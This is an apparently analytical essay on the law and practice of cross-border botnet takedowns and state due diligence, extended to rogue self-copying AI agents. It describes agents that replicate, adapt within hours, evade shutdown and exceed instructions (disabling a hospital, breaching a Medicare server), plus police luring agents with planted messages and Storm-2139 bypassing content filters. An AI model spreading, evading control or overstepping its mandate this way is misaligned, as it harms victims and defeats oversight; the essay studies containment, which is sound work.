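Police generally may not use their powers on another state's territory without its consent. In *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, the legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour warns that hacking a computer in another country may violate that country's sovereignty and could expose the officers to prosecution there.

Redirecting a botnet is the less intrusive method, since the infected computers contact the police server. In 2014 the American authorities stressed that they had never accessed the contents of victims' computers. In the Emotet operation, police went further by distributing a file that changed software on computers around the world, mostly without their owners' knowledge. Police placed the file only on servers in their own countries, and an FBI affidavit specified that foreign agents, not FBI agents, had put it there. Despite this legal care,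 the effect on a computer in India was much the same as if a foreign officer had logged in and deleted the malware.

National laws have become more permissive. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant to search computers remotely if someone has used technical means to conceal where the computers are, or if the hacked computers are spread over five or more judicial districts. Britain and France also widened their police powers that year, according to Wilde and Landi. But an American warrant does not give police another country's consent to a search. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) quotes one commentator who predicted, before the American change, that it would be "the largest expansion of extraterritorial enforcement jurisdiction in FBI history".

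International law offers little clear guidance on cross-border botnet takedowns. In *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, Rosenberg (2023) finds that neither the Budapest Convention nor the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, provides adequate rules. He proposes that police should have to use the least intrusive method available, and that people whose rights are harmed should have somewhere to complain. Wilde and Landi observe that governments broadly accept that these operations can breach sovereignty but often see good reasons for them. If other states don't object as the operations become routine, the practice may eventually become lawful under customary international law.

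That silence might not last through an outbreak. A removal tool sent from an American police server could look to China very much like an American cyberattack, so the clean-up could start a dispute. States could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which kinds of tool foreign police may send and letting each other inspect the code. Wilde and Landi want democracies to standardise consent along these lines, but they note that police cooperation with adversaries is typically impossible.

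### Agents without a command server

Agents that depend on a closed model would be easier to stop than Emotet, since the developer can cut them off. An agent that carries its own copy of an open-weight model would be harder to stop. The nearest precedent is Gameover Zeus, but its computers relied on orders from the gang, so the FBI could make them harmless by intercepting those orders, while an agent that makes its own plans would carry on without them.

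Self-copying agents are also harder to remove remotely. Emotet downloaded the police file through its built-in update system, which a self-copying agent may not have. Police might instead leave messages where agents will read them, to lure the agents to a police server or get them to stop. This could work on software that takes instructions from text, but there is no public record of police trying it on a spreading population of agents. Police could also break into the affected machines through the flaw the agent used, unless the agent had fixed it after getting in.

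Even well-prepared police would have trouble acting quickly enough against an AI agent. Emotet's operators took 291 days to return with altered software, but an agent that can rewrite its own methods might adapt within hours. If it did, a map that took two years to draw would be useless. Investigators can use AI too, and Schurter (2026), in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*, reports that it helped them disable more than 200 servers in June. But faster mapping does not speed up getting court orders in a dozen countries.

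Agents running on paid cloud accounts would in one way be easier to shut down than a botnet. Most computers in a botnet belong to innocent people, so police cannot simply switch them off, but a hosting company can close a fraudulent account on its own machine. The agents also need money for rent. At the one to two dollars an hour that Air and colleagues give for their smaller models, 1,000 copies would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. The National Crime Agency found that Emotet's operators had spent about $500,000 maintaining their infrastructure. Freezing stolen payment cards and cryptocurrency could therefore disrupt rented agents more than botnets, though it would not affect agents on hijacked household devices.

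With a rogue AI agent, police would often have nobody to arrest and no customers to scare away. But if they removed every copy, nobody would have a stake in bringing it back, unless somebody had released it on purpose. Emotet, by contrast, returned because people who had kept their skills and contacts rebuilt it.

These takedowns have fallen far short of removing every copy of the malware. A month after police redirected Gameover Zeus, more than two-thirds of the infected computers still had it. They were harmless only because the criminals could no longer send them commands.

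## What can companies do across borders without waiting for governments?

Private companies can also break up botnets. When criminals abuse a company's software or customers, the company can sue the criminals in civil court and ask the judge for control of their servers and web domains. Microsoft has done this since 2010, and its January 2026 action against RedVDS, a service that rented computers to fraudsters, was its 35th by its own count (Microsoft, 2026). AI developers and cloud companies can act even faster by cutting off their own customers. Neither method needs a prosecutor or a foreign ministry.

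### How a lawsuit takes away a domain

Microsoft can sue criminals under several American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of a break-in sue and prosecutors bring charges. Trademark law applies when criminals imitate Microsoft's name or logo, and copyright law when they misuse its code. Microsoft has also alleged racketeering, which allows it to treat several criminal groups as one conspiracy.

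In June 2026 it sued the people behind Amadey and StealC, two malware programs that shared servers. StealC was also a target of that month's police raids. The court papers, collected in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), show the usual order of events:

1. On 10 June Microsoft filed its complaint in a federal court in Miami. It did not know who the defendants were, so it sued "John Does 1-5", and it asked the court to keep the case secret for the time being.
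2. On 11 June the court issued a temporary restraining order, before the defendants had heard of the case. It also let Microsoft start demanding evidence early and notify the defendants electronically.
3. On 24 June Microsoft published the papers on a website as formal notice. The defendants had 21 days to respond.
4. On 7 July the court issued a preliminary injunction, which keeps such restrictions in place while the case continues.

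Courts normally hear both sides before they take away someone's property, but according to a presentation in ICANN's archive, a warning would give botnet operators time to move the botnet and destroy evidence. The defendants rarely appear in court afterwards either. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, about the Necurs botnet, the court gave Microsoft a permanent injunction by default.

The court orders work because they apply to the companies that run the domain system as well as to the absent defendants. The registries for .com, .net and .org are in Virginia, so an American judge can make them hand over a domain whose owner lives in Moscow. Registries and hosting companies abroad do not have to obey, so Microsoft sends them the evidence and asks for help. Many agree, since the criminals are usually breaking the companies' own terms of service.

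### From Waledac to Lumma Stealer

Microsoft's figures for four of its cases show how the method grew.

| Case | What Microsoft and its partners took or disabled | Infected computers | Help from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | 277 domains | Hundreds of thousands | University researchers in Germany and Austria |
| Rustock, 2011 | Servers at five hosting companies in seven US cities | About a million | Dutch police, China's computer emergency team |
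| Trickbot, 2020 | 120 of 128 servers | Over a million since 2016 | Hosting and telecoms companies around the world |
| Lumma Stealer, 2025 | About 2,300 domains | 394,000 in two months | Europol, Japan's cybercrime centre, foreign registries |

The Waledac order cut most of the botnet's computers off from its operators within three days. But Cranton (2010) conceded in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that the computers were still infected. The same was true of the Gameover Zeus computers four years later.

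Rustock was harder because its infected computers contacted fixed numerical addresses, so Microsoft had to seize the servers at those addresses and not just the domains. Its lawyer Richard Boscovich told KrebsOnSecurity (2011) that he had adapted a trademark rule that lets a plaintiff seize infringing goods without notice, with a court hearing a few days later. US Marshals escorted Microsoft's team into the data centres. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) adds that Dutch police helped dismantle command servers outside the United States, and that China's emergency team blocked Chinese domains that Rustock could have used to recover.

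Microsoft first used copyright claims against a botnet in the Trickbot case. Its *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) explains that more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the botnet's original 69 servers within about a week, then 58 of the 59 the criminals set up as replacements. They returned to court for new orders along the way. They could find a new server, choose a legal method and shut it down in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of being told.

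This is much faster than mutual legal assistance, but it might still be too slow for self-copying agents. If every agent copied itself once every 30 to 60 minutes, the time Air and colleagues measured, one agent could become 8 to 64 agents in three hours. Duo, a security company's news site, pointed out that Trickbot's operators also remained free to rent new servers and rebuild.

By the time of Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program, Microsoft was working closely with governments. Microsoft took the domains, the US Justice Department seized the central command structure, and European and Japanese authorities arranged for servers in their territories to be suspended. The main developer was in Russia, where, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025), he could work openly. More than a year later, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* still listed the disruption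 as ongoing.

### Storm-2139, the closest case in AI

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which was reselling access to Microsoft's AI services. The members had collected stolen API keys, the long passwords that a paying customer's software uses to identify itself to an AI service. They built a tool that used the keys to send requests through their own server and got around Microsoft's content filters. Their customers used the tool to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

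Microsoft first sued ten unknown defendants, and the court let it seize a website central to their operation. The lawsuit frightened some members into emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, while some published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four men in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

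Microsoft had already stopped the abuse three months before it sued, by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) acknowledges that the group would otherwise have kept using them past September 2024. The lawsuit took away the group's website and exposed its members, which may have deterred others.

Cancelling access does not always work so well. The legal blog internetcases (2026) describes another Microsoft case, in which two of the defendants had opened more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that made malware look like trustworthy software. Microsoft revoked over 200 certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on, and internetcases reports that the judge gave this as a reason for an order in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that even then the group tried to move its customers to a different company's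 signing service. A rogue agent that can pass identity checks with fabricated documents could also keep opening accounts.

Storm-2139 is a better precedent for criminal misuse than for an outbreak of agents that nobody controls. Its members were identifiable people who had reputations to lose and could inform on one another. In an outbreak, a lawsuit against "John Does" would have no real defendants to frighten, although a court order to a registry or hosting company could still be useful. The claims might also fail, because American computer-crime law requires an intentional intrusion even in civil cases.

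### Cutting off agents directly

The companies that supply a rogue agent can often stop it without asking a court. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, writes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that a company can revoke the agent's access, isolate the computers it uses, suspend it or put it in a restricted "safe mode". He wants governments to authorise such narrow, reversible steps in advance, and to require official approval before a company enters anyone else's systems.

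The developer of a closed model can shut down an account, which stops every agent on that account at once, whatever country it is doing damage in. This does not stop agents that run on another company's model.

A cloud company can switch off any machine it rents out, whichever model is running on it. But it first has to know that the machine is running a rogue agent, and from outside the machine can look like an ordinary busy server. The agent may also be hiding in an honest customer's account, in which case switching off the machine could take down a shop or a clinic. Some hosts don't want to know what their customers are doing. RedVDS rented out disposable computers for as little as $24 a month, and in one month more than 2,600 of them sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million fraudulent emails a day. Microsoft couldn't expect RedVDS to cut off its own customers, so it seized the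 two domains through which RedVDS did business.

A platform that hosts model files can delete a dangerous one. In the earlier example, deleting the Brazilian programmer's altered model would stop new downloads from that page, but it would not affect the Polish marketing firm's copy, which runs without contacting the platform or the developer. Anyone who has the file can also post it elsewhere under another name, and a little more training changes the file enough that a search for exact copies would miss it.

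Closing accounts cannot recall an open-weight model, and switching off a server removes only one copy. A court can order people it can identify to delete their copies, but the developer may have no list of who downloaded the model. Copyright claims helped against Trickbot but are of little use here, because many open-weight licences expressly allow anyone to copy and modify the files. Deleting the files from the main platforms is still worthwhile early on, particularly if agents download the weights from there each time they set up a new copy.

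### Damage to bystanders

The worst known mistake happened in June 2014, when Microsoft was pursuing two families of malware. Their operators used No-IP, an American service that gives a fixed web name to computers whose numerical address keeps changing. A Nevada judge gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains without hearing from the company. The Register (2014) reported that Microsoft planned to block the criminals' names and let all other traffic through, but its system failed to do so. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly five million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable.

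Microsoft began returning the domains two days later. According to the digital rights group EFF, Microsoft accepted in a settlement that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that No-IP had always responded well to researchers and police. If so, Microsoft could probably have got the criminals' subdomains blocked by asking. Microsoft's own history of the case does not mention the outage.

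Microsoft had drawn complaints before No-IP. After it acted against the Zeus botnet in 2012, a researcher at the Dutch firm Fox-IT alleged that Microsoft had seized legitimate domains, including some that other security companies were using to find infected computers. He also said Microsoft's servers could collect victims' usernames, according to Dark Reading's *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet*.

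Leaving a botnet running also harms bystanders, which is a good reason for a civil seizure to surprise the criminals, but not the company whose service they abuse. A judge can let the plaintiff keep the case secret from the suspects and still hear from an honest company in private. In an outbreak, a cloud company could use an hour's warning to move its innocent customers to other machines.

### Who checks the company?

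In most of these cases, a judge hears technical evidence from only one side, and nobody later disputes it. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls this an ad hoc system and criticises Microsoft's use of emergency orders over a decade. The Belfer Center at Harvard objects on principle that governments "do not leave sea defense to private fisheries". The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don’t Wait for Governments to Lead* argues that private companies can do almost everything except arrest people, and have led many takedowns so far.

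Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* defends the practice, though its authors are among those who ask courts for these orders. It argues that judges can protect absent defendants' rights, and that it would be unreasonable to do nothing while waiting for a complete set of internet rules. Defendants can also return to court. When Google sued two Russians over a botnet in 2021, they got an initial default set aside by arguing that Google had not properly notified them and that the court had no authority over them, but the judge later ruled against them by default, according to SDNY Blog. CSIS's *Civil Takedowns* suggests a specialised court, which would at least give judges more practice at questioning the evidence.

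A court provides some check on what companies do, but when an AI developer or cloud company closes a customer's account, no judge reviews the decision unless the customer sues.

### Relying on American courts

Most of Microsoft's cases have depended on American judges and registries. Criminals can avoid both by choosing a Russian web address and a host that ignores foreign complaints. Other governments may also dislike an American judge deciding which addresses their citizens can reach.

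The method is spreading slowly. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure*, Microsoft first went to a British court in the RedVDS case, because a British company hosted some of the servers and many victims were in Britain. Foreign police and courts have also followed up some of the American cases. In 2024 Microsoft seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced several of the group's members to two to three years in prison.

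### When the company caused the harm

A developer is well placed to stop its own agent but has an interest in how others see the incident. It may close an account quickly and never tell the victims, or describe an accident as a criminal attack. It usually holds the best logs, and it may decide for itself which incidents to report, as OpenAI did in Australia. In Storm-2139, a milder example of this conflict of interest, the harmful images came from Microsoft's own service, and Microsoft wrote the court's account of how criminals got past its safeguards.

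Such a company should not have to wait for an outsider's permission before it stops the agent, but it can be required to keep the evidence. Microsoft sought an order against Amadey and StealC that would isolate and preserve everything on the seized domains until the dispute was over. Regulators could impose the same duty on a developer that shuts down its own agent, and have someone else examine the logs. Baldoni adds that governments' authority "exists only on paper" unless they have enough technical staff to judge what companies tell them.

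### A private quarrel or an arm of the state?

A lawsuit can keep a dispute away from governments. When Microsoft named a man in Iran and another in Hong Kong, it accused them of stealing from its customers and did not accuse Tehran or Beijing of anything. Because the case against Rustock also accused no government, China's emergency team could help an American company without either government conceding anything to the other. The team helped again in 2012, when Microsoft settled with the operator of 3322.org, a Chinese service whose subdomains were spreading more than 500 kinds of malware. The effort blocked 609 million connections from infected computers in 16 days.

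But Microsoft also sues hackers whom it links to the Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean states, and those complaints come close to publicly accusing a government. These cases can coincide with official action. In the same week in 2022, the Justice Department disrupted a botnet run by one unit of Russian military intelligence and Microsoft seized seven domains from another unit, according to a separate article in Lawfare. US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's hacking force, attacked Trickbot at around the same time as Microsoft, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020). MSSP Alert wrote that the two were reportedly not coordinating, but officials in Moscow would have had little reason to believe that.

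The line between private and state action became less clear in 2026. In August a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme that lets private companies, under federal control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that companies may treat a group as criminal unless American intelligence clearly shows a link to a foreign government. AI developers have also moved closer to the military. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology in classified systems.

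China could therefore reasonably wonder whom an American AI company was acting for. In October Microsoft took down three phishing platforms that Chinese criminals used. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) names Japan's police as Microsoft's partner and mentions no Chinese agency, in contrast to 2011 and 2012. Microsoft may have had practical reasons for this, since the investigation began with Japanese victims.

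How a rival government reacts probably depends most on whose computers the company touches. OpenAI can close its own customer's account without offending Beijing, even if the customer's agent is attacking from a server in Shanghai. But if OpenAI sent a tool to that server to remove the agent, Beijing would be as suspicious as if American police had sent it, whether or not anyone in Washington had approved it. The company would do better to send the server's address to China's computer emergency team and ask it to have the machine switched off.

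## What does a state owe others when harm comes from its territory?

A company that traces a rogue agent to a server in Shanghai can ask China's computer emergency team to switch the machine off, but the Chinese government may choose to do nothing. Whether that would break international law depends on the rules of state responsibility, which determine when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. A state can be responsible because it carried out the harmful act itself or because it failed to take reasonable steps against someone else's. Most cases involving a rogue agent would concern a failure to act, and governments disagree about whether the duty to act binds them in cyberspace.

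### When the act is the state's own

The main text on state responsibility is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under them, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the conduct and make full reparation by restoring what the victim lost, paying compensation or, if neither makes up for the injury, giving satisfaction such as an apology.

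The clearest cases involve a state's organs, such as its ministries, army, courts and local councils. Their official acts are the state's acts even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the AI agent also disables a hospital's computers. No international court appears to have decided such a case, but the agency would have trouble using the excuse that the AI agent had exceeded its instructions, because that excuse would not work for a human officer on the same mission.

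The acts of private people count as the state's if they are following its instructions or acting under its direction or control. The commission explains how much control is needed in a longer version of the text, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The leading case is a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. It concerned abuses by the contras, rebels the United States was funding against Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, because heavy subsidies did not prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in question.

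By that standard, the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Google do not make an accident at either company an act of the United States. State ownership of a laboratory would not be enough either, unless the laboratory was exercising government powers or the state used its ownership to bring about the harm.

A government that hired a contractor to attack a foreign network would be in a weaker position. It might argue that the contractor's agent had acted outside its control, since the commentary excludes peripheral conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control". But the commentary also holds a state responsible for acts under its effective control even if someone ignored particular instructions. This argument would therefore be stronger if the agent had attacked unrelated targets than if it had caused excessive damage to the intended one.

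A state can also make a private act its own afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, although it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state when Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, announced that it would go on to pressure the United States. A government that found rogue agents damaging its rivals and ordered hosting companies to leave the agents running could make the attacks its own in the same way.

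The commentary requires a state to identify conduct and adopt it as its own before the conduct can be attributed to it on that ground. Acknowledging the facts, or even expressing approval, is generally not enough. A government can therefore report thousands of rogue copies on its territory without adopting their conduct as its own.

### When the state fails to stop someone else

A state can be responsible for failing to deal with private conduct, though not for the conduct itself. Two older disputes shaped this duty of due diligence.

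A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide fumes across the border and damaged farmland in the American state of Washington. After the United States complained, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the earlier damage and to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on how the smelter could operate. The International Court of Justice has since recognised a general duty to prevent environmental harm to other states. According to the Institut de Droit International (2023), the court traces this duty to "the due diligence required of a State in its territory". Trail was an easy case in one respect, though, because everybody knew the fumes came from the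 smelter.

Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain and Albania disputed the basic facts in the resulting Corfu Channel case. In 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had not warned the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines itself. It said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

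The judgment contains the main elements of the modern duty. A state that knows of a danger and is able to act must take reasonable measures. The court refused to presume that Albania knew just because it controlled the waters, but it accepted circumstantial evidence of knowledge. Albania could easily have sent a warning. A state that does what it reasonably can has met its duty of due diligence, even if the harm still happens.

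Britain also lost part of the case. After the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to gather evidence, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that enters foreign servers to remove rogue agents and collect their logs could face the same objection, even if it is right about where the danger came from.

### The UN norms

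In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under norm 13(c), governments should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. A later group of experts explained the norms in a 2021 United Nations report.

Under the report's guidance, the victim's government should notify the government of the country the activity is coming from. The notified government should acknowledge the notice, help establish what happened, and take reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity. It is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

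The guidance is also meant to separate requests for help from accusations. A government that acknowledges a notice does not have to agree with its contents. Notifying a state does not imply that it is responsible for the act, and neither does the fact that an attack came from its territory. The report adds that governments should substantiate any accusations they make. These provisions would suit the early days of an outbreak, because a victim could ask 30 governments to act before it knew whether any was at fault.

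Under the companion norm, 13(h), states should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious activity threatens another state's critical infrastructure, and should reduce such activity if it comes from their own territory. Each state decides which of its services are critical, and the report gives health care, energy and water as examples. The report also suggests standard forms for requests and replies, and says that offering help can "avoid misperceptions" and reduce the risk of escalation.

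All this depends on states knowing whom to contact. The 2021 report encouraged governments to name diplomatic and technical contacts and discussed a worldwide directory. That directory now exists, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* lists turning it into "a functioning crisis-communication tool" among the remaining tasks.

### Which governments accept a binding duty

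The Tallinn Manual goes further than the UN norms and treats due diligence as law. Its Rule 6 applies to cyber operations that affect other states' rights and cause them serious adverse consequences. According to *Due diligence*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), the manual's experts endorsed the duty unanimously but found no general duty to prevent such operations in advance.

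The manual cannot bind governments, whose own views differ. CCDCOE collects their published positions, which the table groups by how they describe the duty.

| View of due diligence in cyberspace | Published positions |
|---|---|
| A binding duty | African Union, Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
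| A voluntary norm, or no proven binding rule | Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided or unclear | Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Australia is in the first row because CCDCOE counts it there, although Australia's statement uses "should". China says no state "shall" knowingly allow such use of its territory, but it refers to activity that undermines "national security or interests", which is much vaguer than another state's legal rights. Canada expects states to act against serious harm but is still studying whether the law requires them to.

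Britain argues that governments would not have called the norm non-binding in 2015 if they had thought the law already required it. Canada replies that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule on the same subject. Many of the states in the first row derive the duty from sovereignty, which they say gives a state both control over its territory and an obligation to other states. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" debate and argue that states already have a patchwork of protective duties under different parts of international law.

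Israel objects to borrowing the rule from environmental law. It argues that a government can usually supervise a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is a good argument for hackers using rented servers, and equally for agents that have spread across household devices. It is less persuasive for a leading AI laboratory or a large data centre, which a government can inspect and license much as it does a power plant.

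In practice, the groups differ less than the table suggests. The United States sees no general legal duty, but says a state notified of harmful activity on its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. The difference matters most when a state refuses to act. If the duty is binding, the victim state can demand reparation and may be able to respond with measures that would otherwise be illegal. Refusing to follow a voluntary norm may be unfriendly, but it is not by itself a breach.

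### A permanent forum

Governments now have a permanent UN forum for debating this question. A UN working group on cyber security finished in July 2025 after four years, and its members agreed by consensus to create a successor (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The successor, usually called the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It will meet every year and review its methods in the fifth year. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the Mechanism's two specialist groups for 7–11 December 2026. One group will work on specific cyber threats and the other on helping countries that lack expertise.

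The mechanism inherited the 11 norms, the contact directory and the old disagreements. At the July session, Russia called for legally binding agreements and a better directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. Other states think the existing rules are sufficient and want governments to carry them out. Since decisions need consensus, any state can block a new rule. States also blocked 50 of the 92 companies, research groups and other organisations that applied to attend, and did not have to give a reason. Many of those 50 run networks or respond to attacks, and governments would need their help in an outbreak.

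AI may get more attention than before because the mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that month. But the mechanism meets once a year and needs everyone's agreement, so it will not direct the response to a fast-moving outbreak. It could do more good beforehand by testing whether people in the contact directory answer their phones.

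### Can an agent with no owner break the rules?

Norm 13(c) refers to internationally wrongful acts, which under the commission's articles must be attributable to a state. Read literally, the norm would cover a foreign spy agency using Singapore's servers but not an ordinary criminal doing the same. The 2021 report evidently reads the norm more broadly, since it says that a state should not let another state "or non-State actor" commit such acts from its territory. A criminal gang is a non-state actor, but a population of AI agents that nobody directs may not legally count as an actor at all.

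Other versions of the rule fit AI agent incidents better. CCDCOE notes that the Tallinn Manual includes private operations with serious enough consequences, even though private people generally cannot violate international law. The Netherlands' test is whether a cyber activity uses networks on a state's territory and violates another state's rights. It says it could ask a foreign government to shut down servers even if no state was behind the attack. Costa Rica also recognises a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activity. It would apply this duty to some digital harms, without needing to find a wrongdoer.

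Just Security argues that due diligence covers harm from an agent's malfunction as well as from its misuse. This seems the more sensible reading, because rules against letting harm leave a territory would be of little use if a government could ignore an ongoing attack that nobody had meant to start. But the wording of norm 13(c) could give a government an excuse for ignoring one. The specialist groups could remove that excuse by agreeing that the norm covers harmful autonomous activity, which would clarify a voluntary norm without a new treaty.

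Not every incident is serious enough to trigger the duty. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, which would probably rule out the test file that OpenAI's agent left on Australia's Medicare server. The Czech position lists serious consequences for medical facilities as an example of sufficient harm, so an attack that halted a hospital's appointments might qualify.

### When does a government know?

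A specific warning from another government is the simplest way to establish knowledge. A government that received no warning but should have noticed is harder to judge. New Zealand says any binding duty should require actual knowledge. Austria, Norway and several others would also count what a government should have known, and Norway thinks this is easier to show for "publicly known and easily detected malware" than for something new and sophisticated. On that view, a government might be excused for missing a new kind of agent in its first week, but not after other countries had published its traces and the number of agents had been growing for two months.

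If states are responsible only for what they actually knew, governments have a reason not to look. Holding them responsible for what they should have known reduces that incentive, but it puts more pressure on countries that can't afford good monitoring. The African Union's answer is to judge each case by the information, technical ability and money available to the government.

A private company is not an organ of the state, so what it knows does not automatically count as its government's knowledge. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, but there is no public evidence that the American government knew of it then. Australia accepts that states have a duty to act on wrongful activity they know about, but without such evidence it would have struggled to show that the United States had neglected that duty. Laws that make developers report incidents quickly would partly solve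 this problem, because a home government that received a report would know the facts and be obliged to act on them.

Warnings can also go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for a day and a half. If a foreign government had sent a similar warning about agents running in Australia, it could reasonably have said that Australia was on notice, and Australian ministers could truthfully have denied knowing anything. Agreed contact points reduce such disputes because both governments know where a warning must be sent to count as notice.

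### What a poor state must do

Almost every published position adjusts the duty to a state's means. Canada would not expect a country with limited technical ability to respond to something it failed to detect, but would expect a response once it knew. Austria asks states to have some minimum capacity in advance, and says that a state that knows of an attack must at least tell the victim. Costa Rica gives cybercrime laws, an emergency response team and national contact points as examples of diligence.

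Under the 2021 report's guidance, a state that cannot deal with the activity may seek help abroad. The report says that helpers should not use the opportunity to attack the country they are assisting, which addresses one reason a government might refuse help. Estonia includes accepting assistance among the steps due diligence could involve. If that view prevailed, a poor state would not breach the duty by lacking technicians, but it might by refusing suitable technicians from abroad without a good reason.

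This flexibility is fair, but it leaves a serious gap in containment. In the earlier worked example, the outbreak kept growing worldwide because one country removed only 5% of its copies a day. If that was the best the country could do, it had met its obligations, and other governments would have no legal claim against it. They would have to offer help or pay for it instead.

### What the victim may do in return

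If a state breaches a binding duty, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but are used to make the offending state comply. The Czech Republic, Denmark, France and Switzerland say that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures.

In the five-country example, Canada traced the agent that had entered its hospital to a server in Singapore. Suppose Singapore's authorities understood the warning, could easily have had the machine switched off, and did nothing for three weeks. If due diligence binds Singapore, Canada might disable the agent remotely as a countermeasure. It would have to follow these conditions:

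- Canada must first call on Singapore to meet its obligations. It must normally also give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- Canada should choose a reversible measure as far as possible. Isolating the server and keeping a copy of its disk would be safer than wiping it, and would also preserve the evidence.
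- Canada must stop once Singapore complies.

Canada would also commit a wrongful act itself if the server was actually in Malaysia, or if Singapore had been trying to help. Countermeasures can only target the responsible state, so a breach by Singapore would not excuse Canada for entering a server in Indonesia. If the agents were on machines in 30 countries, the victim state would need to show a separate failure by each government, and most of them might have done nothing wrong.

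A state's view of due diligence also limits how it can respond. The United States and Britain doubt that due diligence is a general legal obligation in cyberspace, so they can't easily use a breach of it to justify countermeasures against a country that ignores rogue agents. They could still break off talks or impose sanctions that are lawful without a breach. France rules out armed force in response to a failure of due diligence. It also rejects the view of most Tallinn Manual experts that a victim state could sometimes use force in self-defence on the territory of a state that was unwilling or unable to stop a large attack by a non-state group.

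The plea of necessity may fit incidents involving an ownerless agent better, because it does not require wrongdoing by anyone. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The state must not have contributed to the danger, and its action must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. It may still owe compensation for the damage it causes. The ICJ accepted the principle in 1997, but stressed that it is exceptional and that the state relying on it is not the only judge of whether the conditions are met.

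The commission's nearest example is Britain's response to an oil spill in March 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil towards the coast. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Acting against a server in a foreign city would be harder to justify than bombing a wreck at sea, because the server is on another state's land and an innocent company may be using it. The victim would also have to show that calling the local authorities had failed or could not work in time. After the *Torrey Canyon*, governments agreed on a convention setting out when a coastal state may act against a foreign ship that threatens it with oil, but no comparable agreement covers rogue agents on foreign servers.

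## How do states decide whom to blame for a spreading cyberattack?

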